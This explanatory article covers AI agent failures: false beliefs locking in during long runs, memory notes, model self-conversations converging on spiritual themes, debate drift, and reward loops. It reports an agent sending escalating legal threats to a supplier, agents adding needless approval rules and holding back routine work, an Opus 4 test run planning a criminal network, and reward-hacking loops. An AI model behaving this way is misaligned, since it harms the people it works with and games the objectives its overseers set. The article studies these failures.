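Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, checked its inventory once before a delivery arrived and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier legal threats every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order that had arrived long before. Another Sonnet agent had trouble restocking the machine, blamed its poor sales on the location, and started to research permits for a new site.

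Whenever a model replied without using a tool, the harness sent the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The message contained no information about the delivery, so it gave the agent no reason to revise its belief. In the worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini, the model began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not execute. The model received the same reminder each time and made no working call for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

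Agents rarely recovered, but in one case Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did. At message 245 it declared that its business had failed, and for hundreds of messages it wrote mostly complaints and stories about itself. Around message 1,081, it wrote a story in which the agent reread an old email and noticed its date. The email had arrived after the failed attempt to stock the machine, so the goods must have been there since. The agent tried again, and sales resumed. The email's date had been available all along, but the agent had no reason to check it while it took the failure as settled.

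### Why corrections often fail

*Let It Go* (2026) calls this pattern *narrative lock-in*. An agent forms an explanation that is fluent, consistent and complete, and treats it as an established fact about the task. The explanation then affects how the agent interprets evidence, plans and chooses actions. The study tried to trigger this pattern in four models across eight kinds of task, and reports in preliminary results that it is reproducible and measurable.

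According to the study, corrections from a user, a second model acting as critic, or the agent's own reflection often fail because they may start from the same false premise. In the sales example, a critic that reads only the summary would see that Monday's data is lost and that the agent is asking for a restore. The plan follows from the premise, so the critic has nothing to object to. A better critic would need the original query, which the summary left out. (Anthropic's successful correction also relied on the original session records.)

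A user's correction can also fail because so much of the context contradicts it. If the user writes "the data is fine, I can see it", the agent has to weigh that sentence against a summary, a goal and dozens of steps that assume the opposite. It may conclude that the user is looking at an old copy. But every repetition of the false belief comes from one mistyped query, so it is a mistake to count them as separate evidence.

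A complete explanation is often correct, and an agent that abandoned its diagnosis at every odd result would rarely finish a task. Lock-in is a failure because the agent stops looking for results that could prove it wrong. Anthropic's guidance for Claude Fable 5 includes a useful reminder for agents: "A signal that pattern-matches to a known failure may have a different cause."

### Is it the length of the context or the errors in it?

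Agents tend to go wrong late in long runs, when the context is long and has had time to accumulate errors. Either the length or the errors could be responsible. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary the errors while keeping the length the same.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn, the model received new words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals and measured the accuracy of its next update. An update counted as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

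Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower after about a hundred turns than at the start, which is an effect of length. At the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, which is the self-conditioning effect. Larger models were less affected by length but remained sensitive to errors. However, planted errors largely stopped affecting the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering.

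The encouraging result for reasoning may not carry over to false beliefs. A model that reasons can look up the words and redo the sum, whatever its earlier answers were. In the Pokémon test, Claude could not work out the building's position by reasoning alone. It had to trust its note, find the original record or go and look.

Context length seems to have an effect of its own. In Gemini's Pokémon runs, once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, even though the model could accept more than a million tokens. The Gemini Team describes this observation as anecdotal, and length may not be the only cause, because a longer history also contains more errors and more past actions to copy.

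Backlund and Petersson tried to rule out input length as the sole cause of the collapses in *Vending-Bench*. They compared the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its 30,000-token history filled up. After that, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the input stopped growing.

| Model | Sales stop (day) | History full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
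| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing input cannot fully explain the collapses. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak support for it, because the low value is almost entirely due to Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even a correlation that high would not show that a full history causes collapse, since the amount of text a model writes per simulated day affects both columns.

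Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its input had stopped growing, and Haiku stopped 24 days before its history was full. Neither case fits the idea that agents collapse when their input gets too long. But seven of the nine models stopped selling after their history had filled up, when they were starting to lose their oldest messages. Forgetting could have contributed to some of the collapses, particularly if the agent had not saved the lost information elsewhere.

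In another comparison, GPT-4o mini ran the business with histories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with longer histories did worse, so forgetting was not the main problem. They used their notepads and databases about as often as the agents with shorter histories, so note-taking does not explain the difference. The result is only suggestive, because there were five runs per setting and large differences between runs. Long inputs may confuse the model, or a longer history may keep old mistakes in view for longer.

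A task that takes a person a long time does not necessarily produce a long context. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours, and scored partial success from 0 to 1. The average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest, but on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight tool calls, which leaves an agent few opportunities to make an error and build on it.

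Khanal and colleagues also argue that agents persist in their errors. If each step fails independently with probability $\epsilon$, an agent completes a task of $T$ steps with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so it should succeed on about $0.758^4 = 33\%$ of tasks four times as long. It succeeded on 22.2%. They attribute the gap to errors that persist from step to step.

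Their data do not establish this. If failures merely clustered in the same runs, more runs would avoid failure altogether, and the success rate would fall more slowly than the formula predicts. For example, four steps that each fail 10% of the time all succeed in 66% of runs if the failures are independent, but in 90% if they always occur together. The longer tasks may also have contained harder steps, which would explain the gap more simply. The planted errors and the false Pokémon note show that persistence is real, but these success rates are not good evidence of it.

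### When notes help and when they hurt

One possible remedy for old mistakes that stay in the history is to have the agent keep a separate set of careful notes. Khanal and colleagues tested a simple version of this by running each model in two harnesses, one of which added a notepad where the agent could choose important information to record. That harness inserted all of the notes into the model's instructions at every step. The full study ran each task three times with each harness and covered 23,392 runs.

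For each of the ten models, the notepad either lowered scores on the long tasks or made no difference. In a smaller trial with 19 tasks, it lowered scores for five of nine models. The largest losses were 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.09 for Qwen3 32B, while Mistral Nemo gained 0.05.

This result applies to one kind of memory in fairly short runs. Agents had at most 70 steps, each run started from scratch, and the full history was still in the context, so notes mostly duplicated what was already there. Writing a note also used up a step, and Khanal and colleagues suggest that this overhead caused the loss in the smaller trial. They did not report checking whether the notes were false, so the study does not show that agents were misled by false notes they had written. It also does not cover tasks too long for a single context, where an agent without notes has to start again.

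Memory can help a great deal with tasks like that if the agent manages it well. 机器之心 reports tests of several Claude models on a benchmark in which the model answers questions about a database, learns the correct answer after each one and may save a note. Every question starts a new session, so only the notes carry over. Sonnet 4.6 filled its notes folder with untested guesses about what had gone wrong. Opus 4.7 labelled which facts it had checked. Opus 5 wrote rules for answering later questions and recorded how it knew each rule was right.

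The label "unconfirmed" prevents the error at step 40 of the sales example, where the agent treated a belief it had held at 60% confidence as certain. Better instructions also helped Sonnet 4.6, which often answered without reading its notes. Its score almost doubled when the researchers told it to read them first and to test its guesses explicitly.

The *Pokémon Red* runs show a similar change between model generations. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 notes in 225 folders and earned one badge. It had a file for every battle and every item, and these kept going out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. After the same number of steps, Claude Fable 5 had nine notes and four badges. It kept plans and tested rules, and left out anything already on the screen, such as its position or money. Opus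 5.5 used a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

The early collapses are a poor guide to how often current models fail, because the models tested in *Vending-Bench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest models are much better at deciding what to write down. But the Mt. Moon test, which comes from the same research as these improvements, shows that a single false note can still make an agent fail even when it takes notes competently.

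A note can also be true when the agent writes it and become false later. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts reversed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, as did one that replaced each old entry with the latest one. An agent with no memory scored 0.31. Without memory, an agent has to check the facts again, which helps when they have changed.

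Anthropic suggests instructing Fable 5 to update existing notes instead of duplicating them, and to "delete notes that turn out to be wrong". But the model can only delete a wrong note if it notices the error. Claude didn't see that its note about the Pokémon Center was wrong, because it blamed each fall on something else.

Of the three possible causes, the evidence is strongest for errors in the context, because researchers have both planted and removed them. Length has a separate effect, at least on simple tasks, and it gives errors more time to accumulate. Bad summaries can present a guess as a fact and discard the evidence needed to correct it, but measuring how often they do so would require running the same agent from the same point with two different summaries. The Mt. Moon comparison comes close to this test, but it covers only one note in one game.

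### Caution that builds up

A belief that holds an agent back may be true when it first forms. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on keeping caution "from piling up". The symptoms are that agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. The guide suggests changes to developers' instructions and to the notes and rules that agents carry from one task to another.

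It is easy to see how such rules could accumulate. Suppose an agent deletes a file that somebody needed and writes a note to ask before deleting anything. Later it sends an email too early and adds a note to ask before sending email. Each rule is a sensible response to a real mistake. If every rule covers a random 3% of the agent's actions, then after $n$ rules the share of actions that need approval is

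$$1 - 0.97^n,$$

which is 26% after ten rules and 60% after thirty. These numbers are invented, but the share can only rise as long as nobody removes a rule.

An agent's experience gives it little reason to remove a rule that tells it to ask before acting. When it acts without asking and causes harm, it gets clear evidence that it should have asked. When it asks and the user says yes, it learns only that this action was acceptable, and it may conclude that the rule worked. It never finds out how many of the approved actions would have gone well if it hadn't asked. If a user always approves, the agent may infer that the user wants to be asked.

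In Anthropic's database benchmark, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when researchers told them to record only their failures. The benchmark measured correct answers, not caution, but the result suggests that a memory containing only past failures is a poor basis for later decisions.

Removing an old rule partway through a task can be awkward. The guide tells developers to edit instructions only in new conversations, because on Fable 5.2 the system may reject a stored conversation if its earlier text has changed. In a running conversation, they have to add the new instruction at the end, so the old rule stays in the context and the model has to work out that the later instruction replaces it.

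## Why models left talking to each other converge on the same themes

Some fixations develop without a false belief or a goal. When researchers connect two copies of a language model and let them talk about anything, the conversations often end up on the same few themes, even though nobody prompted the models to discuss them.

The best-known case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence.

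The conversations then followed a similar course, moving from philosophy to effusive thanks and then to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. The ideas were mostly Buddhist or from other Eastern traditions, and supernatural beings almost never came up. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it emerged without intentional training.

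The 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, were similar in their wording. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5%. Emoji use varied much more. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725, about nine-tenths of the total.

Opus 4 sometimes reached the same state even when it was given a specific task or role. In automated safety tests of this kind, about 13% of conversations entered spiritual bliss within 50 turns. In one conversation, another AI tried to get Opus 4 to show dangerous reward-seeking behaviour. Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with hidden servers and laundered cryptocurrency. Later it declared that the system had fulfilled its purpose, and it ended with short lines about a "gateless gate".

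When either copy of the model could end the conversation at any time, the conversation ended after about seven turns. The copies still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

### How the themes changed in later models

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several generations of its models. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, starting from different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table shows the main results, with the share of conversations in brackets.

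| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Cosmic affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Exchanges of single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
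| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The cosmic ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards, but the newer models got stuck in other ways. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised not to answer any further symbol, and the other thanked it and agreed to let this be the last word, but the exchange continued with a turtle emoji.

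These topic figures can't be compared directly with the 90–100% from 2025. The earlier figure counts conversations in which the models explored consciousness or their own existence at all, while the later test assigns each conversation a single dominant topic. A conversation that starts with consciousness but is mostly about gratitude would count only in the first figure. According to the summary page *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, consciousness was the dominant topic in only about 35% of Opus 4's conversations in the newer test. Since the same model had scored 90–100% in the earlier test, the gap must come from how Anthropic ran and scored the two tests.

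The choice of categories also affects these figures. Mythos Preview's "uncertainty" is largely about its own experience, and it often opens by asking the other copy what its experience is like. Anthropic would probably have counted this as a discussion of consciousness in 2025, so the fall from 72% for Sonnet 4 to below 5% for Mythos Preview overstates how much the subject has changed. The loss of the cosmic ending is better evidence of a real change, because Anthropic applied the same categories to all the models in that test.

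The trend is harder to follow beyond Mythos Preview because the table of contents of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists no section on self-conversations.

### Spiritual bliss in other companies' models

Models other than Claude also reach this state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five dialogues for each of seven models. In each dialogue, two copies of the model sent 30 messages each, starting with "Hello!", and the prompt gave them complete freedom. An AI judge assigned every dialogue to one of six phases, from initial greetings to spiritual convergence (phase 5) and symbolic compression (phase 6), in which the messages shrink to a few words or symbols.

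Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B reached the last two phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. One Gemini dialogue ended with the copies sending each other only the word "Presence". Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in earlier phases.

Models that did not drift into bliss could still get stuck on a theme. In one dialogue, two copies of Grok invented a lawsuit about a flood. They kept proposing to "stay inside the flood docket" and then moved on to the next hearing, appeal or sanction. In another, GPT-4.1 nano turned a poem into a myth about a "First Weaver" and ended up explaining how to lay it out as a PDF.

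The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that the bliss pattern had disappeared by the 4.5 generation, but the two studies used different prompts and criteria. Anthropic looked for long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted quiet meditative prose, such as a message about "gratitude and peaceful silence". The newer Claude models may have lost the exuberant form of the pattern but kept a calmer one. Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge that assigned the final phases, so an independent judge would make the result more convincing.

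Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested how the dialogues affected safety. With a finished dialogue in the context, all five models that had room to improve gave safe responses to harmful requests more often, though GPT-4.1 nano improved only marginally. The gains were larger after dialogues that ended in bliss, but those dialogues came mostly from different models than the others did. A dialogue about arithmetic had a similar effect on DeepSeek, so the spiritual content may have contributed little.

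### Where debates end up

A conversation with a set topic can also drift. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial subjects, including school uniforms, the death penalty and *Pokémon GO*. In each 20-turn debate, one model supported a position and the other opposed it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models.

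The models agreed more and argued less as the debates went on. Between the first and last few turns, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite praised each other's dedication until they had almost stopped arguing. Claude Opus 4.5 ended one debate with lines such as "Stillness shared" and "Here."

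Ko and Geiping compared the endings using a program that turns each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They subtracted the average for each debate topic, which removes much of the topic's effect. This gives each model a cluster of endpoints, one per topic, taken from the last turn of its debates with itself.

They measured the separation between clusters with a basin score. Let $W(A)$ be the average squared distance of model $A$'s endpoints from their centre, and let $d^2(A,B)$ be the average squared distance between an endpoint of $A$ and an endpoint of $B$. The score compares the nearest other cluster with the model's own spread:

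$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}.$$

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as a sign that a model's cluster is separate from its nearest neighbour. But the formula guarantees a score above 1. If $D$ is the distance between the centres of the two clusters, then $d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + D^2$, and therefore

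$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B) + D^2}{W(A)}.$$

Two clusters with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, although they overlap completely. Gemini Flash has a high score partly because its endpoints are close together ($W = 0.072$) while those of its nearest neighbour, GPT-4o mini, are more scattered ($W = 0.143$). Even if their clusters had the same centre, Gemini Flash would score 2.99.

The silhouette score gives better evidence that the clusters exist. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The endpoints scored 0.066 when Ko and Geiping grouped them by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. Shuffling the model labels at random almost never produced a score as high as 0.066. Which model is talking therefore affects where a debate ends, but the clusters overlap heavily.

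Two controls suggest that the clusters are not an accident of the set-up. When both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing sides to argue, the conversations still clustered by model. When the researchers repeated some debates with three different random seeds, the endings were similar each time.

### Unequal influence between models

Debates between different models show how much each one adapts to its partner. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the endpoints that two models reach when each debates itself on a topic, and let $m_A$ be the endpoint that $A$ reaches when it debates $B$. The pull on $A$ is the fraction of the way it moves from its own usual endpoint towards its partner's:

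$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means $A$ has not moved towards its partner's endpoint, and a value of 1 means it has moved the whole way. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, averaging 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, averaging 0.67. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano is less certain because it debated only one other model, GPT-4o mini. Haiku clearly pulled four of its five partners more than they pulled it, but its advantage over the fifth, Qwen 3.5, was too small to distinguish from chance.

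When two different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. The endpoints of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68% closer, while those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were no closer.

Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners started to do the same. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two sides had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite agreed with this challenge as well, praising it as a "critical metacognitive insight", and began to analyse the conversation too.

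### Loops from rewriting the same text

Convergence is easier to explain when a model repeatedly rewrites one text and sees only the latest version. Wang and colleagues found that a model repeatedly paraphrasing a text tends to alternate between two similar wordings.

This probably happens because paraphrasing is reversible. If sentence B is a good paraphrase of sentence A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. The model has to change the current wording, but it is much more likely to produce a few forms than any others. It therefore moves from A to B, and the easiest acceptable change from B is back to A.

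Measurements of predictability support this. At first, the model found it hard to reconstruct a text from its paraphrase, as expected, since a person had written the original. After a few rounds, reconstructing a text was almost as easy as paraphrasing it. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required something different from both that and the current one, the two-step cycle became a three-step cycle.

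Other reversible tasks gave similar results. On the scale from the earlier experiment, where 1 means that a text is identical to the version two steps before, paraphrasing whole paragraphs scored 0.80, polishing scored 0.86, and switching between informal and formal style scored 0.65. Translating back and forth scored 0.87, but every second version is in the same language by design, so this score shows only that translating a text and back changes it little. Asking for paraphrases with more varied grammar and sentence structure lowered the paraphrasing score from 0.80 to 0.67, but the cycle remained.

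When two models have reduced their messages to a handshake emoji, each message is a plausible reply to itself, and the exchange can repeat exactly. In an ordinary conversation, a message and its reply usually can't swap places, because a question is rarely a good answer to its own answer. An ordinary conversation also keeps its history.

### Small biases that grow with every turn

One explanation for spiritual bliss, which Ko and Geiping attribute to the writer Scott Alexander, is that each model returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. If a tendency starts at strength $x_0$ and grows by a fraction $g$ in each turn, its strength after $n$ turns is

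$$x_n = x_0(1+g)^n.$$

With a gain of 5% per turn, a tendency is 1.4 times as strong after seven turns and 4.3 times as strong after 30. After 60 messages, the length of the dialogues in the *Worldviews* study, it would be almost 19 times as strong. A weaker theme can also overtake a stronger one if it grows faster. If one theme grows by 5% per turn and another by 2%, the first can start half as strong and catch up after 24 turns. This growth has to level off eventually, because a theme can't take up more than the whole message.

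A gain of this size is realistic. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the average positivity score rose from 0.16 in the first few turns to 0.48 in the last few, which would require a compound gain of about 6% per turn. But a linear increase would fit these two averages equally well, so they don't show that each turn amplifies the one before.

The explanation works less well for opinions. When the models discussed a topic in neutral roles, each settled at its own level of support and did not become steadily more extreme. Amplification, if it is the cause, seems to affect tone and style more than positions on policy.

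A conversation may escalate even without a second model. In another test, Anthropic sent Mythos Preview the word "hi" over and over. The model often responded with a story that grew over dozens of turns, such as an epic about eleven animals from "Hi-topia" and their enemy, "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The repeated "hi" couldn't reflect the model's tendencies back to it, so the growth must have come from the model's own earlier messages in the context. But the stories all differed, whereas two copies of Opus 4 talking to each other kept returning to the same theme. This self-conditioning can therefore explain why a conversation escalates, but not why it converges on a particular theme.

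### The trained assistant character

That choice may come from the character that developers give a model after pretraining, when they train it to be a helpful assistant. Ko and Geiping cite *The void*, a 2025 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, which argues that developers never fully define this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. Without a human partner, the conversation might drift towards whatever mode training reinforced most. (A reward can also create a theme more directly, when it happens to favour particular words.)

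Differences between Claude generations suggest that training plays a role. In the Mythos Preview test, the themes and endings changed from model to model, even though the instructions and conversation length stayed the same. But the test doesn't separate the effects of assistant training from those of pretraining, because Anthropic may have changed both.

The four models that reached bliss in the *Worldviews* study come from four companies, so no single company's training process can be responsible. Something their training has in common could still be. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that such models share pretraining text and go through broadly similar later training, and that developers train some models on the output of others.

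Questionnaire results make it less likely that models converge on bliss because the assistant is naturally blissful. The study asked models whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive, and without a prior conversation they scored below the human average on all four scales. Llama 3.1 70B, the only model that could be compared before and after assistant training, scored lower on three of the scales after it. Free dialogues raised the scores on all four. If the dialogues simply exaggerated the assistant's normal outlook, they should have lowered the scores. However, a model's questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to its tone in conversation, which could be warm all along.

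A more direct test would be to run the same free dialogues with Llama before and after its assistant training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not run dialogues with these two versions.

### Nothing to do and no way to stop

These conversations are also unusual in that the models have no task to finish, receive no new information, and normally can't leave. In the Mythos Preview test, some pairs invented a small project at the start but dropped it within a few turns, then tried to end the exchange or became repetitive.

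Opus 4's early exits fit this explanation, since the models stopped before the spiritual stage when they could end the conversation. But the exits also fit the amplification account, because seven turns leave little time for a small bias to grow. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to keep the conversation length fixed and change only what the models have to do.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues did something close to this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They opened three dialogues with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!" and kept the same prompt, which offered complete freedom. None of the three reached bliss, whereas all five ordinary dialogues did. If the opening made no difference, the chance that the three dialogues that didn't reach bliss would be the three that opened with arithmetic is 1 in 56. Length and freedom alone are therefore not enough to produce the state, at least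 in this model.

The arithmetic gave the models a task, but it also filled the context with text unrelated to gratitude or consciousness. Either could have prevented the drift. A topic alone gives less protection, since Ko and Geiping's debates had one and still became friendlier and more repetitive. A debate has no answer by which both sides could tell they had finished.

The relay agents Ash and Flux couldn't easily end their exchange either, but they had tools and had started from a practical question, and they produced a coordination protocol. This is only one case, but it suggests that agents with a task can loop without turning to spiritual themes. The 13% figure for Opus 4 shows that a task doesn't always prevent those themes.

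The three explanations are compatible. A conversation has time to drift when the models lack work or a way to end it, self-conditioning makes the drift build on itself, and training influences where it goes. The evidence is strongest for the first explanation, because the outcome changed when researchers changed the circumstances.

### Does spiritual bliss count as an attractor?

An attractor has to draw a process in from many starting points and draw it back after a disturbance. Opus 4's free conversations are weak evidence of the first property because they all began in much the same way, with an open-ended prompt and a friendly greeting. The safety tests had much more varied beginnings. Opus 4 could reach bliss even from a criminal plan, but 87% of the test conversations had not reached it within 50 turns.

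Ko and Geiping measured how much a model's turns differed across debate topics, and compared this spread at the start and end of the debates. The spread should shrink if the debates were approaching a single state. It shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 but grew for the other five models. The conversations were also still moving away from their opening topics at turn 20, so many of them may not have settled. Ko and Geiping call the clusters "attractor-like" and describe them as broad regions, which is reasonable as long as it doesn't imply that the conversations would return to them.

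Lopez-Sola and colleagues tracked how quickly their dialogues moved through the six phases. In the dialogues that reached bliss, the rate of change approached zero in the last two phases, which they interpret as convergence on a stable state. The scale partly explains this slowdown, since a dialogue in phase 6 has no higher phase to move to. The dialogues also did not fall back to earlier phases, which is more informative.

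None of these studies tested the second property by pushing a conversation out of its final state and then letting it continue. The debates between different models come fairly close, but the partner keeps influencing the model until the end, so they show where the model ends up under that influence but not whether it would go back afterward.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues added survey questions and harmful requests to the end of finished dialogues and recorded each answer, but they didn't resume the dialogues afterward. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all 42 questions about its worldview when its dialogue was in the context, but answered all of them without it. An earlier conversation can therefore affect how a model responds to a new subject, but this doesn't show that the model would return to the earlier subject.

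To test whether conversations return to spiritual bliss after an interruption, researchers could copy a conversation at turn 30, insert several messages about something unrelated, such as tax forms, into half of the copies, and let all of them continue. They need the undisturbed copies for comparison because, as Kaplanski found, randomness alone can make identical conversations diverge. They should also repeat the test with the spiritual messages deleted from the history. If the conversations return to bliss only when those messages are still there, the messages are causing the return. If deleting them makes no difference, the cause is the model or its instructions.

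## How training rewards create loops and fixations

Developers shape many of a model's habits through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has identified a reward behind the spiritual conversations between models, but rewards explain some other loops and fixations fairly well.

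### When going in circles pays best

Sometimes a loop is the best possible behaviour under the reward as written. Suppose an agent can finish its task for a single reward of 10, or follow a four-step circuit that pays 1 at the start of each lap. Training usually discounts later rewards, here by a factor of 0.99 per step. The circuit is then worth

$$1 + 0.99^4 + 0.99^8 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^4} \approx 25.$$

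After every lap the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so an agent that learns perfectly never finishes. This result depends heavily on the discount, since at 0.97 per step the circuit is worth only 8.7 and finishing is better.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned a loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for getting around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting them each time. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

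### Rewards that cancel out around a circuit

An agent that receives a reward only at the end has little to learn from, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can create a profitable circuit by accident. (The targets in CoastRunners are a shaping reward of this kind, according to DeepMind (2020).)

Rewards added to speed up learning can lead an agent to loop instead of reaching its goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a row of four positions towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point per move. The developer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point each time. If future rewards are not discounted and there is no time limit, repeating this forever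 earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalize it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen explains a solution to this problem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999.

The solution is to give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and to pay the agent only for changes in potential. With discount factor $\gamma$, a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra

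$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still adds 3, but a move back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back therefore reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the shaping.

The same thing happens for any route. Over a run through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

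The sum telescopes because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Without a discount, a circuit that returns to its starting state adds zero. With a discount, the first term shrinks towards zero in an endless run. If the potential is also zero wherever a run can end, the total is always $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every way of behaving and can't change which one is best.

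The agent still benefits because it gets feedback earlier. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with the potentials as its estimates of how good each state is.

For a coding agent, the potential could be the number of tests that pass. The agent described earlier keeps swapping an empty list for a "none" value, which fixes one error and brings back another. A flat bonus for each repaired error would reward every swap. With a potential, the repair adds 1 to the reward and the new error subtracts 1, so the swap earns nothing.

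*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, uses a simpler safeguard. It gives a bonus for a successful tool call only the first time the agent makes that exact call in a run, and gives none for calls that only read information. The agent can't collect more bonuses by repeating a call exactly, but it might still collect them by making many slightly different calls, because the bonuses don't cancel as potentials do.

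### How a reward for nerdiness produced goblins

A reward can also favour behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why ChatGPT kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

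At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT. One of them, "Nerdy", had instructions to use playful language and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The playful instructions could explain some of this. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used Codex to compare the model's reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

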